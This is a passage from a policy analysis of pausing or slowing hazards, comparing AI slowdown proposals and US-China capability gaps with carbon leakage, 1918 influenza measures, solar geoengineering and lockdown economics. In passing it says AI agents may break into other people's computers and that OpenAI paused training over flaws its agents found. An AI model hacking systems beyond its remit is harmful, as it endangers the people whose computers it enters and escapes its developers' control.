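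The MIRI treaty would give governments far more power, including the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse it. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This defence depends on superintelligence being near, since otherwise people would live under surveillance that had not spared them the greater danger.

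The remaining critics think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

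Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for audited risk reports and outside evaluators but doubts they would restrain a company that did not want to cooperate. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another for its own use. He also thinks AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

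### Where governments stand in December 2026

None of these limits was in force in early December. The US government has promoted a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. He also welcomes the government's work with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it would not slow development or let either country inspect the other's chips.

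US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the prospects for regulation. Any federal bill will also have to specify whether states can set stricter rules. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think states should be allowed to.

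The public may favor a slowdown more than its representatives do, since 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they might not accept the sacrifices a halt would require. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and adding stricter ones as political support grows. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both national and international rules, though less so about national ones. It also argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives.

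## When only some actors slow down

No worldwide limit on AI is close, so any slowdown in the next few years will probably leave some developers out. A partial slowdown can gain a lot of time or almost none, depending on how the hazard comes about. Global warming depends on the world's total greenhouse gas emissions, so a country that cuts its own helps even if others do nothing. Superintelligence may be different, because the first developer to build it could endanger everyone. If so, a leader that stops alone gains time only until the next developer builds it.

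### Adding up and arriving first

Suppose a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 units and leakage is 15 per cent, meaning that emissions elsewhere rise by 15 units. World emissions then fall by 85 units. If a fall of 100 units would have delayed warming to a given temperature by 12 months, a fall of 85 delays it by about ten. The cut still gains some time unless leakage reaches 100 per cent.

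The limit is stricter for a hazard that arrives with the first actor to reach it:

delay for the world = length of the pause or the leader's lead over the nearest actor still working, whichever is shorter

If a developer that is three months ahead pauses for six months, the world gains at most three months, and the developer ends up three months behind. The world can gain more time if more developers pause. In the table, two US developers would build a dangerous system in months 12 and 15, and a Chinese developer would do so in month 19.

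| Who stops | Length of pause | First arrival | Delay for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | Month 12 | – |
| The leader | 6 months | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Both US developers | 6 months | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Both US developers | 12 months | Month 19 | 7 months |

If the leader was also the most careful developer, its pause gains three months but lets a less careful rival arrive first.

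Many hazards have elements of both structures. Each laboratory that alters flu viruses adds its own chance of an accident, so a laboratory that stops removes that chance whatever the others do. Similarly, a country that takes its missiles off alert at least reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch, even if no other country does the same. An AI developer that pauses may prevent its own agents from breaking into other people's computers, even if the pause does not delay superintelligence at all.

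### Carbon leakage in models and in trade data

Carbon leakage happens in two main ways. Factories that face a carbon price can lose business to foreign competitors that do not face one. When some countries burn less fuel, its world price falls, which encourages others to burn more.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged 14. A few models give far higher figures. One by Mustafa Babiker (2005) reached 130 per cent by assuming that heavy industry can relocate easily and that buyers do not care where their steel comes from.

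Economists who look for leakage in actual data usually find less. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no sign in trade flows that the EU's carbon market had moved emissions abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, found none inside more than 1,000 companies that could have shifted production between their own plants. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that countries with binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol imported goods embodying about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without such targets.

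The results from the EU are only partly reassuring. Carbon prices were low in the years these studies cover, and the EU gave exposed industries most of their emission permits for free. Studies of trade and companies also miss leakage through fuel prices, which accounts for much of total leakage in many models.

The EU is replacing the free permits with a border charge, which has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at the EU permit price less any carbon price already paid abroad. They will start buying certificates for 2026 in February 2027, and the charge reaches its full level only in 2034, so nobody can yet measure its effect on leakage. In Branger and Quirion's comparison, border charges reduce leakage by about 6 percentage points when other assumptions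 stay the same. Border charges cannot stop leakage through fuel prices, and a foreign producer can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

### How far apart AI developers are

In AI, the size of the lead limits how long those ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind US ones and that the leading US companies are a few months apart, but he does not say how he measured either gap.

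Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index and measures how long Chinese models take to match a US score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The index can also be used to compare US companies roughly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, almost exactly what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored three and a half months earlier. However, the margin of error is about three points either way. At the average rate of progress, three points take more than three months to gain, so the real gap could have been close to zero.

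Other measures of the gap with China mostly give similar results:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.
- On hacking tasks, a British government institute estimated that models with freely downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025 (The Decoder).
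- In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch comparison of two recent models that found a gap of six to seven months.

The US lead over China in AI can look small on one test and large on another. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in September the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Less than two months later, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent behind on another index, with 47 points against 65. LiveBench scores cannot exceed 100, so two models near that limit can have similar scores even if one is many months ahead.

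Most of these comparisons use released models, so they may understate the lead of a company with a stronger unreleased model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### Whether followers slow down too

The limit assumes that followers keep their speed when the leader stops, which is doubtful if they depend on copying the leader. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (The Decoder). Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

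ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares following the leader to cycling in another rider's slipstream. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow US developers closely. Besides distillation, Chinese companies can read about methods that have already worked, buy similar training data and perhaps steal secrets.

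The limit could be considerably higher if the follower relies on copying the leader. Suppose the leader stops 12 months short of a dangerous system, and a follower seven months behind moves at full speed until it catches up, then at half speed because it has nothing left to copy. It catches up after seven months and needs another 24 to finish. The leader's pause could then gain up to 19 months, instead of the seven it would gain if the follower kept moving at full speed. The half speed is only an assumption, and mtslive, in *America First*, points out that nobody knows how to separate copying from the Chinese developers' own skill. Those developers have invented several techniques that US companies now use. Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier far on its own, which fits the higher limit.

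It also matters whether the leader pauses training or delays releases. If it pauses training but still sells its best model, followers can copy that model until they catch up. If it keeps training but releases each model six months late, followers lose about six months of new models to copy, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk finds that delaying releases protects the US lead better than limits on computing power do, but delays do not slow the leader's own progress. Google and OpenAI can do the research themselves, so other followers' reliance on copying is no reason to expect them to slow down when Anthropic does.

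A leader that pauses may also lose influence. Amodei thinks this influence works through competition for recruits and customers, which rewards good safety practices, and he concedes that a company in second place still has some. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding Mythos back, yet it had the highest-ranked public model again by late November. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The EU has even less need to be ahead, because foreign companies follow its rules to sell there.

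### Slowing China by withholding chips

A leader can also make room for a pause by slowing the follower, which widens the lead. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the United States slowed by more than its lead, so he wants strict controls on chip exports. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. If they always want a larger lead, the United States will never use the one it has to slow down.

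The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Anthropic credits the controls with helping to preserve a large US lead in computing power. An analysis it cites puts the total capacity of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If computing power at the frontier doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a country with 4 per cent of the leader's would be about 28 months behind. The measured gap in capability is only about seven months. China also has other sources of chips, and copying and efficient use of chips probably explain part of the difference.

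Some of those chips were obtained illegally. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips (Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). Chinese companies could use others legally by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*).

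US policy has also changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. His administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies by the end of May, although in July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived.

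By autumn China itself was holding up deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. Denying a rival a technology may push it to build its own, as with Iraq after Osirak. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of its effort.

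Chinese model releases do not show whether the controls work. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases since then for lack of chips, and Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could widen to nine months. The controls were in force throughout the period in which Epoch measured an average gap of seven months, so they have clearly not stopped China from following, but it might have caught up without them.

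### Ways to bring others along

A conditional commitment lets an actor offer restraint without the risk of restraining itself alone. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a joint pause was conditional. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a cool reception from government and industry, and notes that Anthropic released a new model five days later. In climate policy, the EU similarly promised to cut its emissions by 30 per cent by 2020, instead of 20, if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never judged that they had. In 1991, by contrast, President Bush stood down US bombers first, and Gorbachev responded within eight days.

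Rivals can accept shared standards more easily than stopping because they give up less. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI followed within days, though Mowshowitz doubts that either has fully kept the promise. Fudan University points out that no independent body exists to verify a slowdown.

Border charges put pressure on countries that have promised nothing. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both steps could reduce what Chinese and Turkish exporters owe under the EU's border charge, though both governments had planned carbon markets before the charge existed. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization.

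The Montreal Protocol provides the best evidence for treaties. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a factory could not move to one of them and export from there. China and India joined after richer countries agreed to help pay for substitutes, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol had no such ban. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

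The chip export controls in MIRI's draft treaty would put similar pressure on countries that stayed out. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was easier to sustain because industry was developing substitutes. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for the advantage it might expect. Fudan University also warns that several generations of AI could appear while governments are still negotiating.

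## What happens when the measure ends, and whether the time was used

How strongly a hazard rebounds depends on what built up while people held it back. A lockdown leaves people who can still catch the disease, which is why the reopenings of Hong Kong and mainland China were so deadly. Iran restored and then expanded its enrichment after 2019 because it still had its centrifuges and the people who ran them. A similar rebound happened in American cities in 1918, and one could also follow a pause in AI or a sudden end to sunlight reflection.

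### American cities in 1918

When influenza spread across the United States in the autumn of 1918, city governments closed schools, churches and theatres and banned gatherings, some much earlier in their epidemics than others. Most kept these measures in place for about two to eight weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*.

*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compared 17 cities. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50 per cent lower than the others, but their total deaths that autumn were only about 20 per cent lower, and the second difference was statistically less certain.

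Philadelphia allowed a city-wide parade 11 days after its first reported civilian cases and waited another five days before closing schools and banning gatherings. St. Louis acted two days after its first cases. Weekly excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia peaked at 257 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and at 31 in St. Louis while its measures were in force, about an eighth as many. But by the end of December, St. Louis had recorded 347 deaths per 100,000, about half of Philadelphia's 719. St. Louis had lifted its measures in mid-November, and deaths had climbed again.

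As in Britain, the measures had left many people susceptible. If the reproduction number starts at 2, it is still 1.6 after 20 per cent of a city's people have been infected, and the epidemic grows quickly when the city reopens. After 45 per cent have been infected, the number is 1.1 and the epidemic barely grows. So in 1918, cities with a mild first wave tended to have a worse second one. National Geographic's *How some cities ‘flattened the curve’ during the 1918 flu pandemic* reports that no city had a second wave of high death rates while it kept its measures in place.

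Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities. They estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent, and often by very little because cities introduced them too late and lifted them too early. San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City did best, cutting transmission by up to 30 to 50 per cent. Ferguson told Scientific American that "largely they were just delaying the inevitable", and all four cities still had a second peak.

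For San Francisco, the model suggests that deaths would have been 25 per cent higher without the measures, and more than 90 per cent lower if the city had kept them from September 1918 until May 1919 (Medical Xpress (2007)). But there was no influenza vaccine to wait for, so most of the people spared by the longer measures would still have been susceptible if the virus had returned later.

Economists who studied the Great Influenza Pandemic agree that public health measures lowered peak deaths but disagree about whether they substantially reduced total deaths. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, found that the measures flattened the curve but had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on overall deaths. The measures lasted about a month on average. Barro first described this short duration as the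 likely reason for the weak effect, but in his revision he described it as only one possibility. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, estimated that fast and strict measures cut peak deaths by half and total excess deaths by 24 to 34 per cent.

The historical records show what cities ordered, which may differ from what people did. CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* quotes an expert who thinks nobody will ever know how people behaved, and Hatchett's reply that the outcome matters more than which behaviour produced it. That reply is reasonable for a mayor deciding whether to close schools, but it is less helpful for predicting a rebound, because people who stay at home out of fear may go out again when deaths fall, whether or not the city has lifted its orders. Bootsma and Ferguson's results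 suggest that people cut their contacts when many were dying.

### Sunlight reflection and termination shock

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The particles would mask the warming caused by greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If emissions continued, the masked warming would grow every year. If the spraying then stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

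Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use simulations of how the climate responds to a sudden change in heating. About a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. Losing particles that had offset 1 °C of warming would therefore add about 0.5 °C in ten years. Human activity already warms the world by 0.27 °C a decade, so the total would be nearly 0.8 °C. If the particles had offset 2 °C, their loss alone would add about 1 °C in a decade, twice the fastest rate models project for very high emissions without sunlight reflection.

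Parker and Irvine think rapid warming after the spraying stops is much less likely than most earlier work assumed, because the spraying would have to hide a lot of warming, stop suddenly and stay off for many months. They consider 0.2 °C a decade a tolerable rate of extra warming, so a programme that hid 0.4 °C or less could stop at any time. A larger one could stay within that rate by taking 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling.

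Even an abrupt stop would leave some time to respond. The particles fall out of the stratosphere gradually:

share of particles left after t years = e^(−t)

About 92 per cent of the sprayed particles would remain after a month, and the amount would take more than eight months to halve. The oceans also take time to warm. Somebody could therefore resume spraying within a few months, before temperatures had risen much. Some other ways of reflecting sunlight would leave only weeks to restart. Particles sprayed to brighten clouds over the sea, for example, fall or wash out within days.

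Strong cooling would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so a terrorist attack would be unlikely to disable them all. Parker and Irvine assume that spraying costs $12.5 billion a year after an initial $50 billion for equipment. At that price, the United States or China could lose 70 per cent of its economy and still pay for the programme with less than 1 per cent of what was left. A government that wanted to end the spraying would also have to stop every other country capable of continuing it.

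These protections depend on governments preparing them. Few countries could build hundreds of suitable aircraft in the months available, so somebody would have to keep spares ready. Parker and Irvine expect governments to do this because neglecting it would be reckless, but they cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people took too few precautions. A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic might stop the spraying everywhere, and the survivors would then face rapid warming.

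The protections also create a fairness problem. If no country can end the programme alone, a poor country that suffers droughts because of it cannot either. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that their analysis strengthens the worry that the world could become locked into sunlight reflection.

### Whether sunlight reflection would buy time

The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that when a society needs a long time to solve a problem, a technical fix can give it that time. Some climate researchers apply this argument to sunlight reflection, which they would use for a few decades to lower peak temperature or slow warming while countries replaced fossil fuels and adapted.

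How long spraying would have to continue depends on emissions. MacMartin, Keith and colleagues calculated in 2014 that limiting warming to 0.1 °C a decade would take 40 years of spraying if emissions fell fast enough to keep warming below 2 °C. It would take 160 years with moderate emissions and about 800 with very high ones. No government can promise to maintain anything for 800 years, so in the last case the spraying would be effectively permanent.

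Philosophers who have examined the argument for using sunlight reflection to gain time think it justifies doing so only under strict conditions. Sunlight reflection must add to emission cuts and not replace any of them, it must have a realistic end, the countries it affects must have a say, and no better option can be available. They also see a contradiction in the usual case for it. Advocates say it is necessary because governments will cut emissions too slowly, but they call it temporary because they expect governments to cut emissions quickly. If governments do cut emissions quickly, sunlight reflection may be safe enough to permit, but there would be little reason to use it.

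Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, traces the wider dispute to the same disagreement about what to expect of political actors. People who think a fast energy transition is still possible see the research as a distraction, while those who have given up on one see a practical way to limit the damage.

Fast emission cuts would still leave decades of warming, and slowing it would help farmers and ecosystems adapt, so the contradiction is less damaging than it looks. It does mean that advocates can't use the argument for a world that keeps emitting heavily. The moderate case is the hardest, because 160 years is finite but far longer than most political agreements last. Advocates would also have to show that the prospect of cooling did not weaken emission cuts. When researchers presented the idea to panels of ordinary citizens, the panels wanted faster cuts so that nobody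 would need it, but governments and fossil fuel companies may react differently.

### Computing overhang in AI

During a pause in AI, an overhang could build up because chip makers would continue to improve and sell chips. The rapid catch-up afterwards might be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. He sought cases where an outside event, such as a war or a ban, interrupted a clear trend while an important input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed.

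The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke the record. The record then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach its earlier trend. Few people had spent much money on the record, and if it had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner.

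Optical cables also show a pause and a catch-up, but that pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing methods improved, so alcohol seemed a promising case. Heninger found no good price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

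He suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Genetic research, for example, resumed under new rules after Asilomar. During a pause, investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. A pause also reduces demand for the input. Very fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for some specialised chips. If developers could not use more chips, manufacturers would have less reason to improve them or build new factories.

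The relationships in Gan's scenario of an AI company show how much this last point could matter. In each row, developers halt for 12 months when they are 18 months from AI that outperforms top human experts, and computing power then returns to its old growth rate.

| Growth in computing power during the halt | Computing power at the restart | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 4 times | About 5 months |
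| Half the old rate | 2 times | About 8 months |
| Stops | Unchanged | 12 months |

If investment recovered slowly after the halt, the delay could exceed 12 months.

Heninger's search makes a large overhang less likely but does not rule one out. Few of the technologies he examined can have had an input that doubled every six months, as computing power does in Gan's scenario. His point about demand also applies mainly to long pauses that cover most developers. Chipmakers are unlikely to cancel a factory because Anthropic has postponed one training run by six weeks. However, computing power grows by only about 17 per cent in six weeks at Gan's rate, so such a short pause would create little overhang. The risk is greatest for a halt of a year or more that everyone expects to end on schedule, since investors would keep buying chips in preparation.

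### What people did with the time

Rebound does less harm if people have dealt with the danger by the time the measure ends. The table compares what they were supposed to do in each case with what they did, and marks the cases where nobody set a task.

| Case | Task for the interval | Who was responsible | Finished? | What remained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, first lockdown | Expand testing and plan for a second wave | The UK's four governments | Testing grew, planning failed | Most people still susceptible |
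| New Zealand | Vaccinate 90 per cent of eligible people | Government | Yes, before Omicron spread widely | Few old people unprotected |
| Hong Kong | Vaccinate the old | Government | No | Most over-80s unprotected |
| Mainland China | Vaccinate and boost the old | Government | Partly | Nearly everyone uninfected, many old people without a booster |
| Iran, 2015 agreement | No fixed plan for replacing the limits when they expired | The seven governments that signed | No | Centrifuges and the skill to improve them |
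| Iran, strikes of 2025 and 2026 | Agree on what to do with the enriched uranium | Iran and the United States | No | About 440 kg that inspectors cannot locate |
| Iraq after Osirak | None | Nobody | – | Scientists, reactor fuel and a stronger wish for a bomb |
| North Korea, 1994 freeze | Build two new reactors, then dismantle the old ones | The United States and its partners, then North Korea | No | 8,000 fuel rods and a working reactor |
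| Nuclear alert, 1991 | Destroy the Minuteman II missiles taken off alert | United States | Yes, by 1997 | Thousands of warheads still on alert |
| Methane cuts | Bring carbon dioxide emissions to about zero | All governments | Not yet | Emissions of 43 billion tonnes a year |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Assess the hazards and write safety rules | Scientists, then NIH | Yes, in 1976 | Rules that most of the field accepted |
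| Bird flu research, 2012 | Explain the work and let governments review their policies | Researchers and governments | Partly | Published methods and the same dispute |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Weigh risks and benefits, then adopt a policy | US government | Yes, in 2017 | A review that considered only four proposals |
| US suspension, 2025 | Write a stricter policy and create a review body | US government | Policy issued in July 2026 | Projects suspended until the review body exists |
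| Mirror bacteria | Agree on safeguards before anyone can make them | Nobody in particular | No | Steady progress on mirror parts |
| OpenAI, 2026 training pauses | Secure its research systems | OpenAI | Largely, by its own account | Outsiders had not checked all the repairs |
| Anthropic, 2026 delay | Improve security and alignment | Anthropic | Due in January | Not yet known |
| Proposed legal limits on AI | Make AI controllable | Developers and a future regulator | Not begun | – |

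Several of these tasks addressed the danger poorly. Destroying the Minuteman IIs did nothing about false alarms involving the missiles still on alert, and the 2014 pause led to a policy that did not settle which experiments were acceptable.

### What explains good use of the time

People may use the time better if a remedy is already under development, because they know what to prepare for, but having one does not guarantee this. New Zealand could order vaccines and plan clinics, and British hospitals could adopt dexamethasone as soon as the trial results came out. Hong Kong and mainland China also had vaccines but left many of their oldest residents unprotected. The reactors promised to North Korea were of a proven type, but builders had barely started on them when the deal collapsed. A known remedy was not essential either. In 1974 nobody had safety rules ready for recombinant DNA, and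 OpenAI began its September pause without knowing which flaws its agents would find.

Tying the end of the measure to readiness should also help, because people who want it to end then have a reason to finish the preparations. New Zealand's vaccination target had this effect, and OpenAI restarted training only after making repairs. Hong Kong and mainland China set no such condition. But the condition helps only if the measure can hold until it is met. Delta reached New Zealand before most people had been vaccinated, and a faster outbreak could have overtaken the vaccination programme.

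The freeze in North Korea is a clearer counterexample, because each delay in building the new reactors also postponed the dismantling of the old ones. The 2014 funding pause ended when its policy was ready, but the policy satisfied neither side. The Minuteman stand-down had no readiness test, yet the United States still retired the missiles. It also matters who judges readiness, since the influenza researchers ended their own pause in 2013 before the American rules they had hoped for were settled.

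The remaining explanation is that people lose interest when a measure works. Hong Kong's success at keeping the virus out probably made vaccination seem less urgent, and Britain subsidised restaurant meals in the summer of 2020, when it needed to plan for the autumn. New Zealand is a poor test of this because the Delta outbreak kept up the pressure to get vaccinated.

A visible threat does not always lead a government to use the time it has. Omicron was a visible threat throughout 2022, but by late November mainland China still had not given most people over 80 a booster. Work can also continue after a threat has faded. The United States destroyed its last Minuteman II silo six years after the Cold War had ended. The START I treaty required the destruction, so the work did not depend on people remaining afraid.

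None of the three explanations fits every case. An end date tied to readiness works best where one organisation could do the work itself. New Zealand's health service could vaccinate people and OpenAI's engineers could repair their own systems, but the North Korean deal needed several governments to keep cooperating for a decade. For AI, a readiness test is likely to work better for securing computers than for alignment, because nobody yet knows what finished alignment work would look like.

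## What the time cost

Direct government spending is often a small part of the cost of a delay. Closed businesses lose output, and people wait longer for benefits such as new medicines. A delay can also create new risks, as the strikes on Iran did by ending most inspection. Economists add up these costs and compare them with the harm the delay prevents, which usually means putting a price on deaths.

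### The price of a prevented death

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a large group of people would pay to prevent one death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. The Cato Institute explains that economists derive the figure from the labour market, where workers give up pay to avoid dangerous jobs. US agencies use about $10 million.

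British health officials use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in good health. NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund, generally accepts those that cost up to £30,000 per QALY. If a person who dies of Covid-19 loses ten such years, preventing the death is worth £300,000, about a twenty-fifth of the American figure. The American figure is based on what people would pay to be safer, and NICE's on what a health service with a limited budget can afford.

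Economists must also compare a lockdown with what people would have done without one. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to track visits to more than 2 million US businesses in spring 2020, comparing neighbouring places under different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Economists who attribute the whole fall to the orders therefore overstate their economic cost, and they overstate the benefit if they assume nobody would have taken precautions anyway.

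EconoFact's *How Effective Were Pandemic Lockdowns?* (2024) cites a US study in which stay-at-home orders had no significant effect because people were already staying at home, and another in which the orders made people more cautious by spreading information.

### Two verdicts on lockdowns

In *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?*, Thunström and Newbold (2020) discuss a study they had published with colleagues that spring, which found that distancing in the United States was worth its cost. In *Stay at home, protect the National Health Service, save lives*, Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020) found that Britain's first lockdown was not worth its cost. The British column shows the case from their study that is most favourable to the lockdown. *The cost of lockdown on Britain's economy*, a news report on the study, gives the loss in that case as £70 billion,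 which implies about 430,000 prevented deaths.

| | United States (Thunström and Newbold) | Britain (Miles and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1.24 million | About 430,000 |
| Value of each | $10 million | £300,000 |
| Total benefit | $12.4 trillion | £130 billion |
| Lost output | $7.2 trillion | £200 billion |
| Result | Gain of $5.2 trillion | Loss of £70 billion |

The American and British estimates differ mostly because they use different values for preventing a death. With the British value, the American benefit would shrink to about $0.5 trillion, far below the cost. With the American value, the British benefit would exceed £3 trillion. At £30,000 per QALY, the British lockdown's £200 billion cost equals the value of preventing 667,000 deaths, so the benefit would have fallen short even if the lockdown had prevented all 510,000 deaths in Report 9's worst case. But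 NICE accepts up to £50,000 per QALY for treatments at the end of life, and using that figure alone would turn the £70 billion loss into a small gain.

Both studies also rely on questionable assumptions about what would have happened without the restrictions. The American study assumes that without distancing 287 million people would catch the virus, yet output would fall by only 2 per cent. The British study attributes two-thirds of the output lost in 2020 to the lockdown. If the share were 12 per cent, as estimated for the effect of orders on the fall in consumer visits in the United States, the lockdown would have cost about £36 billion and would have had to prevent 120,000 deaths to justify that cost. The American share is only a rough guide to Britain, where the rules were stricter than in much of the United States.

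Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam also found that distancing had very large benefits, worth $7.9 trillion for the United States. According to ProMarket, they compared distancing with a "no policy" scenario based on Imperial College's simulation, so their figure includes lives that voluntary caution might have saved anyway.

### What a 13-week account leaves out

Miles and colleagues also asked whether Britain should have kept its full lockdown for another 13 weeks from mid-June 2020. They estimated that this would have cost at least £220,000 per QALY. Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, objects that they stopped counting in mid-September. In their worst scenario for easing the rules, 7,572 people a week would be dying by then and the number would be rising, compared with 13 a week under continued lockdown. They gave no value to this difference, which is what a delay is meant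 to gain.

The low-infection position is worth more if treatment or prevention is likely to improve. Kent uses an estimate that dexamethasone could have prevented at least 8 per cent of Britain's deaths if doctors had known about it from the start. If researchers found one such treatment every three months, the death rate would be 22 per cent below its original level by March 2021. He also shows that the method can favour easing every week when decisions are made one week at a time, but favour lockdown when a single decision covers the whole period.

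Miles and colleagues replied that a lockdown leaves fewer people immune, so a later wave would be worse without a vaccine. Kent accepts this but thinks it unreasonable to assume nothing will improve. Vaccination began in December 2020, so he was right that the time had value. But Britain had already eased its rules that summer, and deaths stayed low until the autumn, so the full extension was probably unnecessary.

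Thunström and Newbold list children's lost learning among the costs they left out. In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 per cent of a normal school year's learning. School closures caused only part of this loss, since the pandemic also disrupted families in other ways. Cato adds the loss of personal freedom, which has no market price. As for the harm from the disease itself, Kent thinks that serious and lasting illness among survivors may have cost as much as the deaths.

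### Methane by the tonne

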